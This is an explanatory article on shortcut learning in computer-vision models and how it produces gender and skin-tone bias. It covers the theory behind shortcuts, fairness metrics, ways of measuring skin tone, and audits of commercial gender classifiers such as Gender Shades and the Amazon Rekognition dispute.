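# Shortcut learning and gender and skin-colour bias in deployed vision models

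## What a shortcut is and how it can disadvantage a group

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to solve a task by a rule that works on examples like the ones they trained on but fails elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a computer vision model (a program that answers questions about images) that has to recognise cows. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so the model can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Models can learn similar shortcuts from pictures of people. A model that sorts faces into women and men may depend on make-up, and one that tags hair as blond may depend on whether the face is a woman's. When a model relies on gender or skin colour, or on something that varies with them, its mistakes fall mainly on some groups of people.

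The vision models discussed here perform several tasks. Gender classification labels a photograph of a face "woman" or "man". Other face-attribute models estimate age or hair colour, or whether someone is smiling. Face matching compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Image labelling describes a whole scene, with anything from single tags to full captions. In all of these tasks, gender and skin colour are protected attributes, meaning personal characteristics that should not change how well or how fairly a system treats someone. In gender classification, gender is also what the model is meant to predict.

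### Shortcuts among other decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern. When stars and moons could appear in any of these positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location instead of shape.

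They define a shortcut by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Some rules fail even on the training pictures. "Star if there is a white pixel" is one of these, because moons have white pixels too. Other rules fit the training pictures but fail on new ones from the same source, which is overfitting. In this example, at least three rules work on both sets of pictures. One uses shape, one uses location, and one counts white pixels, which works because the moons happen to be smaller. Only the shape rule keeps working when the position and size of the objects change. Shape is the intended feature, meaning the one the people who set the task want the model to use. The other two rules are shortcuts, because they work on data like the training data but fail when a coincidental correlation in that data no longer holds.

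An ordinary test set cannot expose shortcuts. Developers usually shuffle the images they have collected and hold some back for testing, so location predicts shape as well in the test images as in the training images, and all three rules score equally well. Collecting more images in the same way does not help, because even very large datasets contain systematic biases, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. Telling the rules apart requires images for which they give different answers.

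The definition depends on a human judgement about which solution is intended. Nothing in the star and moon pictures marks shape as the right basis for the answer, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Nobody will argue about stars, but people might argue about faces. People use hair length to guess gender, and whether a classifier may do so depends on what its makers want from it.

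*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a stricter, statistical definition of a shortcut. It splits the input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but in use it carries no such information. The definition is clear, but it leaves out features that only become less informative. Lipstick will probably always be some evidence about gender, but it is weaker evidence in some places than in others, and that is enough to make a rule based on it fail.

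### Three routes to group bias

A model may use the protected attribute itself as a shortcut. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes models that rely on gender or race because it correlated with the label in training, and that then make systematic errors on minority subgroups. For example, if nearly all the blond people in a training set are women, a model that uses gender to predict blond hair will miss blond men.

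A model may also use a correlated cue, a visible feature such as make-up, hair length or background that is more common in one group than in another. Even without a misleading correlation, a model may disadvantage a group because it had too few examples of that group to learn the intended features well for its members.

In photographs, the line between using an attribute and using its correlates is blurry, because an image has no field marked "gender", only pixels showing hair, jaws and clothes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such correlates "redundant encodings", which are why withholding the protected attribute from a model does not work. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have fixed this, because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women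 colleges.

Researchers disagree on whether scarcity of data counts as a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues count it as a shortcut strategy when a model focuses on the majority group despite high error rates for everyone else. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the word similarly broadly, calling the land-bird majority in an experiment on pictures of land birds and water birds "another shortcut". The core-and-spurious definition does not cover a shortage of examples, which involves no spurious feature. Here "shortcut" means only the use of a protected attribute or a correlated cue. The broader sense would make bias from scarce data a kind of shortcut bias by definition, so we could not ask how much bias comes from each. The remedies also differ. More photographs of a neglected group should help with scarcity, but they will not remove a shortcut if they contain the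 same correlation.

Bias can also arise when nothing is wrong with what the model learned, for instance when a camera underexposes dark skin or a system applies a cut-off score that suits one group better than another.

### The lipstick rule

A hypothetical training set contains 500 women, 90% of whom wear lipstick, and 500 men, 2% of whom do. The rule "lipstick means woman" correctly classifies 90% of the women and 98% of the men, or 94% of people overall. A rule based on jaw shape correctly classifies 85% of each sex. Anyone choosing the rule with the higher overall accuracy would pick the lipstick rule, even though it is less accurate for women than for men and the jaw rule is equally accurate for both.

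Nor does it help to use both cues. Suppose they vary independently within each sex, and take the training faces that have no lipstick but a jaw that points to "woman". About 43 of them belong to women and 74 to men, so "man" is still the better guess. Lipstick wins every disagreement, and the most accurate way of combining the two cues turns out to be the lipstick rule again. (Training also has leanings of its own towards some features, but in this example accuracy is enough.)

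The rule can be applied to two hypothetical populations. In group A, 60% of women wear lipstick, compared with 20% in group B, and the rate among men is the same as before.

| Share classified correctly | Training set | Women, group A | Women, group B | Men, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick rule | 94% | 60% | 20% | 98% |
| Jaw rule | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The lipstick rule misclassifies 40% of the women in group A and 80% of those in group B. If group B has darker skin on average, anyone who sorts the results by skin tone will find a large gap in error rates, even though the rule does not use skin. With equal numbers of women and men, and the women split evenly between the groups, the rule's overall accuracy is 69%. It is less accurate than the jaw rule whenever fewer than 72% of women wear lipstick.

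### Measuring errors by group

The simplest measure is accuracy by group, such as the share of correct answers among darker-skinned women. Its usefulness depends on how finely the groups are divided. The lipstick rule is 59% accurate across group B, which has equal numbers of women and men, but this average hides that it is wrong for four in five of the women. Researchers who study shortcuts therefore tend to define groups by the correct label and the attribute together, as *ShortcutProbe* (2025) does with water birds on water backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these groups, which is 20% for the lipstick rule.

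Hardt and colleagues proposed a criterion called equalised odds. It requires that, among people with the same true label, the model's answers do not depend on the protected attribute. For a gender classifier and two skin-tone groups this means two equations:

Pr(answer "woman" | woman, group A) = Pr(answer "woman" | woman, group B)

Pr(answer "woman" | man, group A) = Pr(answer "woman" | man, group B)

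The lipstick rule satisfies the second condition, at 2% in both groups, but fails the first, at 60% against 20%. Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalised odds that requires equality only among people whose true label is the advantageous one. Demographic parity is a different criterion, which requires a model to give each group the same proportion of positive answers. A classifier that never makes a mistake always satisfies equalised odds, but it can fail demographic parity if the groups differ in how often the true answer is "yes".

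A face-matching system computes a similarity score for two photographs and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match occurs when the system matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. If scores tend to be higher in one group, using the same threshold for everyone can produce different error rates between groups.

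None of these measures identifies a cause, because they depend only on the true label, the group and the model's output. Hardt and colleagues prove that quite different underlying structures can produce identical statistics of this kind. For example, a classifier that relies on jaw shape but was trained on few women from group A and almost none from group B could have exactly the same 40% and 80% error rates as the lipstick rule. Distinguishing the two classifiers requires examining or changing what is in the images.

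### Sorting people by skin colour

To compare groups, researchers must first assign each photograph to one. The oldest skin-type scale in common use is the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet treatment. Its types run from I (always burns, never tans) to VI (never burns); the two darkest were added later. The first large audit of commercial gender classifiers introduced the scale to algorithm testing in 2018.

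Fitzpatrick type measures how skin reacts to sunlight and is a poor guide to its colour. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) asked 345 volunteers for their Fitzpatrick type and measured their faces with a colormeter, a calibrated instrument held against the skin. Fitzpatrick type accounted for 48% of the variation in measured lightness, compared with 72% for whether the person identified as Black or White. Howard and colleagues add that a type assigned by raters from a photograph, as is usual in vision research, is not really a Fitzpatrick type.

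The sociologist Ellis Monk created the ten-shade Monk scale for judging appearance. Google's *A closer look at the research* announced its release for anyone to use. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, compared scales with instrument readings from dermatology patients and found that Monk categories grouped similar colours slightly better than Fitzpatrick types did, though both grouped them weakly. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, by Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), annotators labelling the same people chose the identical Monk tone 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, found that photographers in India and the United States mostly agreed, but that the Indian photographers chose noticeably lighter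 tones for a few images.

Race also affects how people rate skin tone. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of eight people to about 1,500 raters. Raters placed Black subjects about two steps darker on the Monk scale than White subjects with the same measured skin lightness, whatever the rater's own race. Eight faces are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but results broken down by human-rated skin tone may partly reflect perceived race.

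Researchers can instead compute skin colour from pixels. The usual colour space has three values: lightness L\*, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a\*, from green to red, and b\*, from blue to yellow. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) recommend measuring both L\*, for skin tone, and the hue angle, arctan(b\*/a\*), which runs from red towards yellow. In CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, they classed 26% of faces as dark but only 6% as both dark and yellowish. A light-to-dark scale would miss this scarcity because it barely captures hue. Many other studies use the individual typology angle, arctan((L\* − 50)/b\*) in degrees, which leaves out a\*.

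Pixel values depend on the lighting and the camera as well as the skin. In the photographs that Howard and colleagues examined, the lightness of a single person's face varied by 38 or 39 units on average from image to image, three times the 13-unit gap between the average lightness of the Black and White groups. In *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) converted typology angles into Fitzpatrick types. The results matched dermatologists' labels 22.9% of the time, while always guessing the most common type would have matched 51.3% of the time. Controlling the camera makes a big difference. In Howard and colleagues' data, the correlation between photographs and the colormeter was 0.92 with one device and a correction for a grey background, compared with 0.45 for images from varied devices and days.

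Bad measurement can also lead researchers to the wrong cause. Howard and colleagues simulated face-matching scores that depended on skin lightness, age and gender but not on race. They then used a standard statistical procedure to choose the factors that best explained the scores. With colormeter readings of lightness, the procedure included lightness in 97.2% of runs and race in 16.5%. With lightness taken from poorly controlled photographs, it included lightness in only 29.2% of runs and race in 99.6%, because race stood in for the badly measured lightness.

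Thong and colleagues defend pixel measurements by arguing that apparent colour is all a model receives. That seems right for testing whether a model's output responds to colour in the image. But it does not settle whether the model works less well for dark-skinned people, because a dark image may show a light-skinned person in a dim room.

### What a gender label records

Most image datasets record gender as one of two values, usually chosen by an onlooker. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image collections, treats these labels as perceived gender expression and notes that neither gender identity nor sex assigned at birth can be inferred from a picture. Some newer datasets word their labels to reflect this. *FACET* (2023) had annotators choose between stereotypically female attributes, stereotypically male attributes and attributes outside the binary. *A Step Toward More Inclusive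 People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) offered "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown", and left out "non-binary" because it describes an identity rather than appearance.

A binary label leaves non-binary people out of the results. It can also misgender transgender people, and a model that repeats the error is then counted as correct. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which uses binary perceived gender for practical reasons, acknowledges that this adds to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets and models. Labels based on perceived gender can also hide shortcuts. If annotators take lipstick as a sign that someone is a woman, they will label some women without lipstick as men, and a model that relies on lipstick will be scored as correct when it misclassifies those women.

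## Theory of why training favours shortcuts

Most vision models learn by ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, which makes the model's average error over all the training examples as small as possible. Training can achieve this perfectly and still produce a shortcut, because a shortcut may be part of the most accurate rule for the training data. Neural networks also rely on some cues more than accuracy alone would justify, and most of the theory tries to explain why.

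### When the shortcut is the most accurate rule

In the lipstick example, lipstick outweighed jaw shape whenever the two disagreed, and the odds show by how much. Take a face with bare lips and a feminine jaw. The training set has as many women as men, so the odds of "woman" start at 1 to 1. If the cues vary independently within each sex, each one multiplies the odds by the share of women who have it divided by the share of men who have it:

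Bare lips: 0.10 / 0.98 = 0.102

Feminine jaw: 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.67

Both together: 0.102 × 5.67 = 0.58

Odds of 0.58 to 1 mean a probability of about 37% that the person is a woman, so the best possible rule classifies the person as a man. Jaw shape would have to indicate gender correctly for more than about 91% of people to outweigh the missing lipstick.

In group B, where only 20% of women wear lipstick, bare lips are weak evidence that a person is a man. They multiply the odds of being a woman by 0.80/0.98, or 0.82, and a person with bare lips and a feminine jaw has an 82% chance of being a woman. But the training set contains no sign of this, so a larger network or one trained with a better algorithm would still classify that person as a man.

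### Simplicity bias

Networks may also rely on a cue because it is simpler, even when it is no more accurate than the alternatives, or less accurate. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie on one side of a point and all the negative ones on the other, but the boundary needs four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands. Colour, for instance, separates white swans from bears with a simple boundary that fails only on polar bears, while shape needs a more complicated boundary but makes almost no mistakes.

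"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" proves a theorem about a network with one hidden layer. The training data have one simple feature, one feature with three alternating bands, and many features that are pure noise. Either informative feature alone predicts the label perfectly. After training, the weights on the simple feature are roughly √d times larger than those on the banded feature, where d is the number of features, and the weights on the banded feature have barely changed from their random starting values. The network makes almost no errors on new data of the same kind, so its accuracy does not reveal that it has learned only one of the two features.

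Shah and colleagues also tested standard image networks on pictures that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. One network could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone, but networks trained on the combined pictures used only the digits. Shuffling the digits between pictures reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference.

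In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while each of several complex features always did. Small networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right. The same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even on data just like the training data, although the lipstick rule does not.

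*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier researchers used artificial datasets like these because they lacked a general definition of a feature, and features are easy to define in such data. The paper gives a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Nobody can yet count the boundary pieces for a feature such as jaw shape in a photograph.

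### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is one way an easily learned feature can crowd out others. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to their weights to reduce the loss (the measure of error). Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, each example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. This probability is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once the network has learned to use lipstick as a cue, it may give "woman" a probability of 0.99 for a woman who wears it, which leaves 0.01 for the wrong answer. Her jaw is as informative as before, but the network now learns only about one-fiftieth as much from it at each step.

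Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turn this into a theorem. They give each feature a strength s, which measures how prominent it is in the training data, and a response z, which measures how much the trained network's output depends on it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

If feature 1 is the stronger feature and the two features overlap in the training examples, making feature 1 even stronger makes the network less responsive to feature 2. The proof covers two features, two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

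In one thought experiment, a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, training has no errors left to correct, so the network does not learn chess, even though every page contains the information it would need.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training pictures showed blond men. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 94.6%, but accuracy for blond men was 40.4%. A penalty meant to prevent starvation raised accuracy for the worst-performing group to 83.2% without any new photographs, so scarcity was evidently not the only problem, and ordinary training had missed useful information in the existing pictures. The comparison is not perfectly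 clean, because they tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, which may have made the network more likely to answer "blond" in general.

Starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature is still reliable when the model is in use, failing to learn the weaker ones does no harm and may prevent overfitting.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, look instead at the solution that training reaches. They built a task with a stable feature that always gives the right answer and a shortcut that only correlates with the right answer. The trained model still depended more on the shortcut, using it for the examples where it worked and overfitting to the rest. Its loss had fallen to about a billionth, so training had not got stuck. They attribute the result to a bias towards the maximum-margin classifier, which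 leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest examples.

This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose networks learned a narrower gap than they could have. The two findings may concern different gaps. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a boundary can be far from the examples in a network's internal representation but close to them in the input. The researchers agree that networks favour shortcuts in these settings but have not settled on one explanation.

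### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that affect how much a network uses a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Some use of a shortcut can be statistically optimal, as with lipstick, so they measure only the excess:

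shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the best possible classifier

In one experiment, researchers generated data from two features and made one of them more available by multiplying its values by a constant. When both features were 90% predictive, networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive than the other. This bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with ordinary nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

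A mathematical analysis of wide two-layer networks agrees with this. In a linear network, availability has no effect on the relative sensitivity to the two features. In a network of ReLU units (the common kind that output zero for any negative input), the feature with the larger product a × μ has more influence, where a is the amplification and μ rises with predictivity. By this formula, a feature that is 85% predictive has more influence than one that is 90% predictive once its amplification is about a quarter greater. The formula relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, but it does not show that the bias is large.

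Larger features in an image can be more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape helped predict the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. Hair and background take up much more of a portrait than the jawline, so they may have a similar advantage, though this experiment did not involve faces.

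In another experiment, they trained networks to label CelebA faces "attractive" and varied how well smiling predicted that label. As smiling became more predictive, accuracy rose for faces where the two labels agreed and fell for faces where they disagreed, by much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Smiling was evidently the more available feature. But attractiveness is an annotator's opinion, so it is hard to say what the intended feature would be.

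*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label, so the two are not independent in practice. The paper's measure also misses a shortcut if the network learns another one first. This limitation is serious for faces, where make-up, hair and clothing may all predict gender.

### A proof for the XOR problem

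LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a nonlinear network throughout its training. The network has two layers of weights and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a random batch of examples.

Each example in their setting is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small proportion, λ, of examples. The remaining numbers are noise. Earlier work had proved that, without the shortcut, a network of this kind can learn XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d.

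Suppose that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after as much training as XOR alone would need, the following holds with a probability close to 1:

accuracy on examples that follow the shortcut ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

accuracy on examples that break the shortcut ≤ d^(−C)

Here C is a positive constant. For large d, the network is right about nearly every typical example and wrong about nearly every exception. Yet a perfect rule exists, and the network could have learned it from the same amount of data without the shortcut.

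Intuitively, the shortcut gets a head start because it predicts the label by itself, so the first updates already move its weights in a consistent direction. The gradient towards XOR is weaker by a factor of about √d. Both sets of weights then grow exponentially, and the shortcut's lead means the network learns it first. Once the network classifies typical examples confidently, they contribute almost no gradient and the XOR weights nearly stop growing, much as in gradient starvation. Examples that contradict the shortcut still contribute large gradients, but there are too few of them to make much difference.

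More exceptions can change the outcome. In simulations with 100 numbers per example, the network learned XOR when λ was large enough, but it also kept the shortcut, with separate groups of units for each. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved only a simplified version of this case, with a single unit.

Li, Gai and Zhang appear to reach the opposite result in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). They treat training examples as players in a game and conclude that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while descent on small random batches favours the intended feature. In their experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. But they assume that the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and the intended feature. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the part for the intended feature never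 develops, and the batches are large enough to remove most of the randomness. Both results can be true, but neither shows how batch size affects a face classifier.

### Users who leave

A service that retrains on data from its own users can make a gap between groups wider over time. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of each group by a simple equation:

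users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the model's error rate for that group rises. Suppose this share is one minus the error rate, and that 1,000 people from each group join in every round. At fixed error rates, a group with 10% errors levels off at 10,000 users and a group with 40% errors at 2,500. The next model minimises its average error over a training set in which the badly served group is a quarter the size of the other, so errors for that group may increase further.

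A gap in accuracy can develop even between groups that start out equal. In one simulation, two groups of 1,000 users began with similar, high accuracy under a shared decision boundary. By chance, one group lost slightly more users. Retraining then moved the boundary in favour of the other group, and more users left. After 500 rounds, the training data contained almost nobody from the shrinking group.

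Hashimoto and colleagues derive a condition for this kind of collapse by comparing how strongly the groups' errors respond to a change in the mix of users with how well the mix can absorb that change. In their smallest example, a model has to guess one number for two equal groups whose true values are −1 and +1, so the fair guess is 0. If the share of users who stay is e^(−error), where error is the squared distance from the truth, the first quantity is 4 and the second is about 3.4. Because the first is larger, the fair guess is unstable, and any small imbalance eventually drives the model towards serving one group.

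Departures can also make a shortcut look more reliable. Suppose 1,000 women from group A and 1,000 from group B join a service in each round, and the lipstick rule misclassifies 40% and 80% of them, respectively. The number of women using the service levels off at 2,500 from group A and 1,250 from group B. Lipstick is worn by 40% of the women who join but 47% of those using the service. Retraining on these users would still improve a model originally trained on data in which 90% of women wore lipstick, provided the developers kept equal numbers of women and men.

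The evidence from people is limited and concerns text. Hashimoto and colleagues had 1,000 online workers retype tweets in African-American or Standard-American English using an autocomplete system, then asked whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate users leaving and did not observe anyone actually leave. This model of users leaving suits a photo app that retrains on its customers' pictures better than a border gate, which travellers may have no choice about using.

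### From small models to face classifiers

The theorems concern small or simplified networks and data with a few features that the researchers defined. They give good reason to expect shortcuts in face classifiers, but they do not predict whether a particular classifier will use lipstick, hair length or skin colour, which depends on the training pictures and the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have learned the location shortcut in their star and moon pictures.

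*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments to rank cues by how much networks rely on them. The researchers built training sets in which several cues all predicted the label perfectly, then tested networks on images where the cues disagreed. With simple coloured shapes, three kinds of network all relied most on colour. With faces from UTKFace, a dataset with labels for ethnicity, gender and age, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour. That is plausible, but faces in different ethnic categories also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not vary skin colour separately.

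None of the three labels (ethnicity, gender and age) alone accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where all the cues agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled, but a mixture of the known cues could produce the same pattern. For example, a network that took a majority vote of the three would be right whenever they all agreed, but would match each one only 75% of the time when they varied independently.

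## Audits of commercial gender classifiers

An audit tests a finished system on real photographs and breaks down the results by group. Auditors need no access to the model or its training data, only an account that lets them submit pictures, so most of what outsiders know about commercial gender classifiers comes from audits. An audit can show that a classifier makes more errors on some groups than others in a particular set of photographs, but identifying which feature led to the errors is much harder.

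### The parliament photographs

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a face-analysis service from the Chinese company Megvii. Existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned people. In IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, only 22 of the 500 people were darker-skinned women. A classifier could have mislabelled all 22 and still scored over 95%.

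Gender Shades built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six countries have many women in parliament, and the African and northern European countries differ widely in skin type. Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final Fitzpatrick skin types. The paper grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, because a type estimated from a photograph can easily be off by one. The gender labels were based on names, titles such as Mr and Ms, and appearance.

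The tests took place in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that each classifier mislabelled.

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

All three classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the benchmark but between 61% and 72% of the mistakes, depending on the classifier.

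Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "woman" answers that were wrong. But their figures are consistent only if they give the share of each group that the classifier got wrong. For the South African portraits, they list a true positive rate of 100% for Microsoft on darker women, yet they also report that darker women accounted for all of Microsoft's errors there. They seem to have swapped the names of the true positive rate and the positive predictive value.

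### Photo quality, thresholds and hair

Poor photographs are one possible explanation for the gap, since default camera settings often suit light skin better than dark. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal also varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the 437 South African portraits separately, because they were consistent and high-resolution and included both lighter and darker people. Microsoft still mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women in this group, Face++ 36.0% and IBM 33.1%, while none of the three mislabelled any lighter women.

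This makes national differences in photography an unlikely explanation for most of the gap. But only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, and a classifier with a true error rate of 5% would have about a one-in-four chance of making no mistakes on a sample that small. Consistent lighting also does not guarantee equal exposure, because a camera set for light faces can lose detail in dark ones.

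Another possible cause is the threshold that separates "woman" from "man", which could explain much of the gap for Face++ but little of it for IBM. Face++ mislabelled more than a third of darker women but almost no darker men, whereas pictures too dark to read would be expected to cause mistakes in both directions. As a rough check, suppose that each classifier's internal scores for darker women and darker men follow bell curves of equal width. A different threshold for darker faces could then have reduced Face++'s error rate to about 8% for both sexes. The same calculation for IBM gives about 22% for both, because its classifier already mislabelled about 12% of darker men and a new threshold would mostly exchange one kind of mistake for the other. Outsiders could not test the bell-curve assumption, because Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label and IBM added only a confidence score.

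A shortcut based on hair length could produce the same figures without using skin tone. A classifier that labelled everyone with short hair a man and everyone with long hair a woman would match the Face++ results if 34.5% of the darker-skinned women and 6% of the lighter-skinned women had short hair, and fewer than 1% of the men had long hair.

The benchmark cannot rule this out because its skin-tone groups also differ in many other ways. About 97% of the darker women sat in African parliaments, and about 91% of the lighter women sat in Nordic ones. Comparing these women by skin tone therefore also means comparing women from different countries, who differ in hair length, make-up, dress and facial structure. Restricting the comparison to South Africa removes the differences between countries but not the others.

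Buolamwini and Gebru judged that skin type explained the errors better than picture quality did, but they did not claim to have found the cause. They wrote that "darker skin alone may not be fully responsible for misclassification", and that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. Press accounts often went further than the paper and said that the classifiers fail on dark skin. Separating the effect of skin tone from those of hair and make-up takes experiments that change one of them at a time.

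### The re-audit

The three companies received the results in December 2017, before publication, and all released new versions within months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested these versions on the parliament photographs in August 2018. They also tested classifiers from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered.

| Classifier | Darker women mislabelled, May 2017 | Darker women mislabelled, August 2018 |
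|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Neither Amazon nor Kairos mislabelled any lighter men. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that publicly naming companies led them to improve. The poor results of the two newly audited companies fit this, but they are weak evidence because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too.

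The re-audit used the same photographs, so they must have contained enough information to classify nearly all the darker-skinned women correctly. This is strong evidence against image quality as the main explanation for the earlier errors, at least for Microsoft and Face++.

The improvement does not settle whether the original fault was a shortcut or a shortage of data. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos publicly cited more varied training pictures, but none published details of what it had changed. More pictures of darker-skinned women would help a classifier that had seen too few of them, but would also help one that relied on hair length if enough of the women in the new pictures had short hair. A company could also have moved a decision threshold. The auditors had not shared the photographs, but the original paper contained everything needed to reassemble the set, so some of the improvement may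 be specific to the 1,270 people in it.

### The dispute with Amazon

Amazon rejected the findings in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post by Matt Wood, who ran the artificial-intelligence business at its cloud division, AWS. Wood objected that the auditors used an old version of Rekognition, the company's image-analysis service, which had received a major update in November 2018, and that they did not state a confidence threshold. He also objected that they used facial analysis, which estimates attributes such as gender, to draw conclusions about facial recognition, which matches faces.

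The complaint about the old version is fair, but it doesn't invalidate the August result, because an improvement in November doesn't show that the product on sale in August worked well.

Wood was right that gender classification and face matching use different models and that an error rate for gender does not give a rate of false matches. Twenty-six researchers answered him in an open letter in April 2019. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* lists among them Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. According to DevClass, the signatories replied that the re-audit had never claimed to measure the accuracy of matching and had argued for testing commercial systems on groups that combine traits, such as darker-skinned women. They still asked Amazon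 to stop selling Rekognition to the police. A gender audit alone is weak support for that request, and tests of face matching provide better evidence.

*Note to Press* (2019), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), accepted that some systems had been less accurate on darker and female faces. It argued that the re-audit overstated the problem by ignoring how confident the classifier was in each answer. Counting only confident answers can change the result. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women on its own version of the test, compared with the auditors' 17.0%, because it included only answers with a confidence above 99%.

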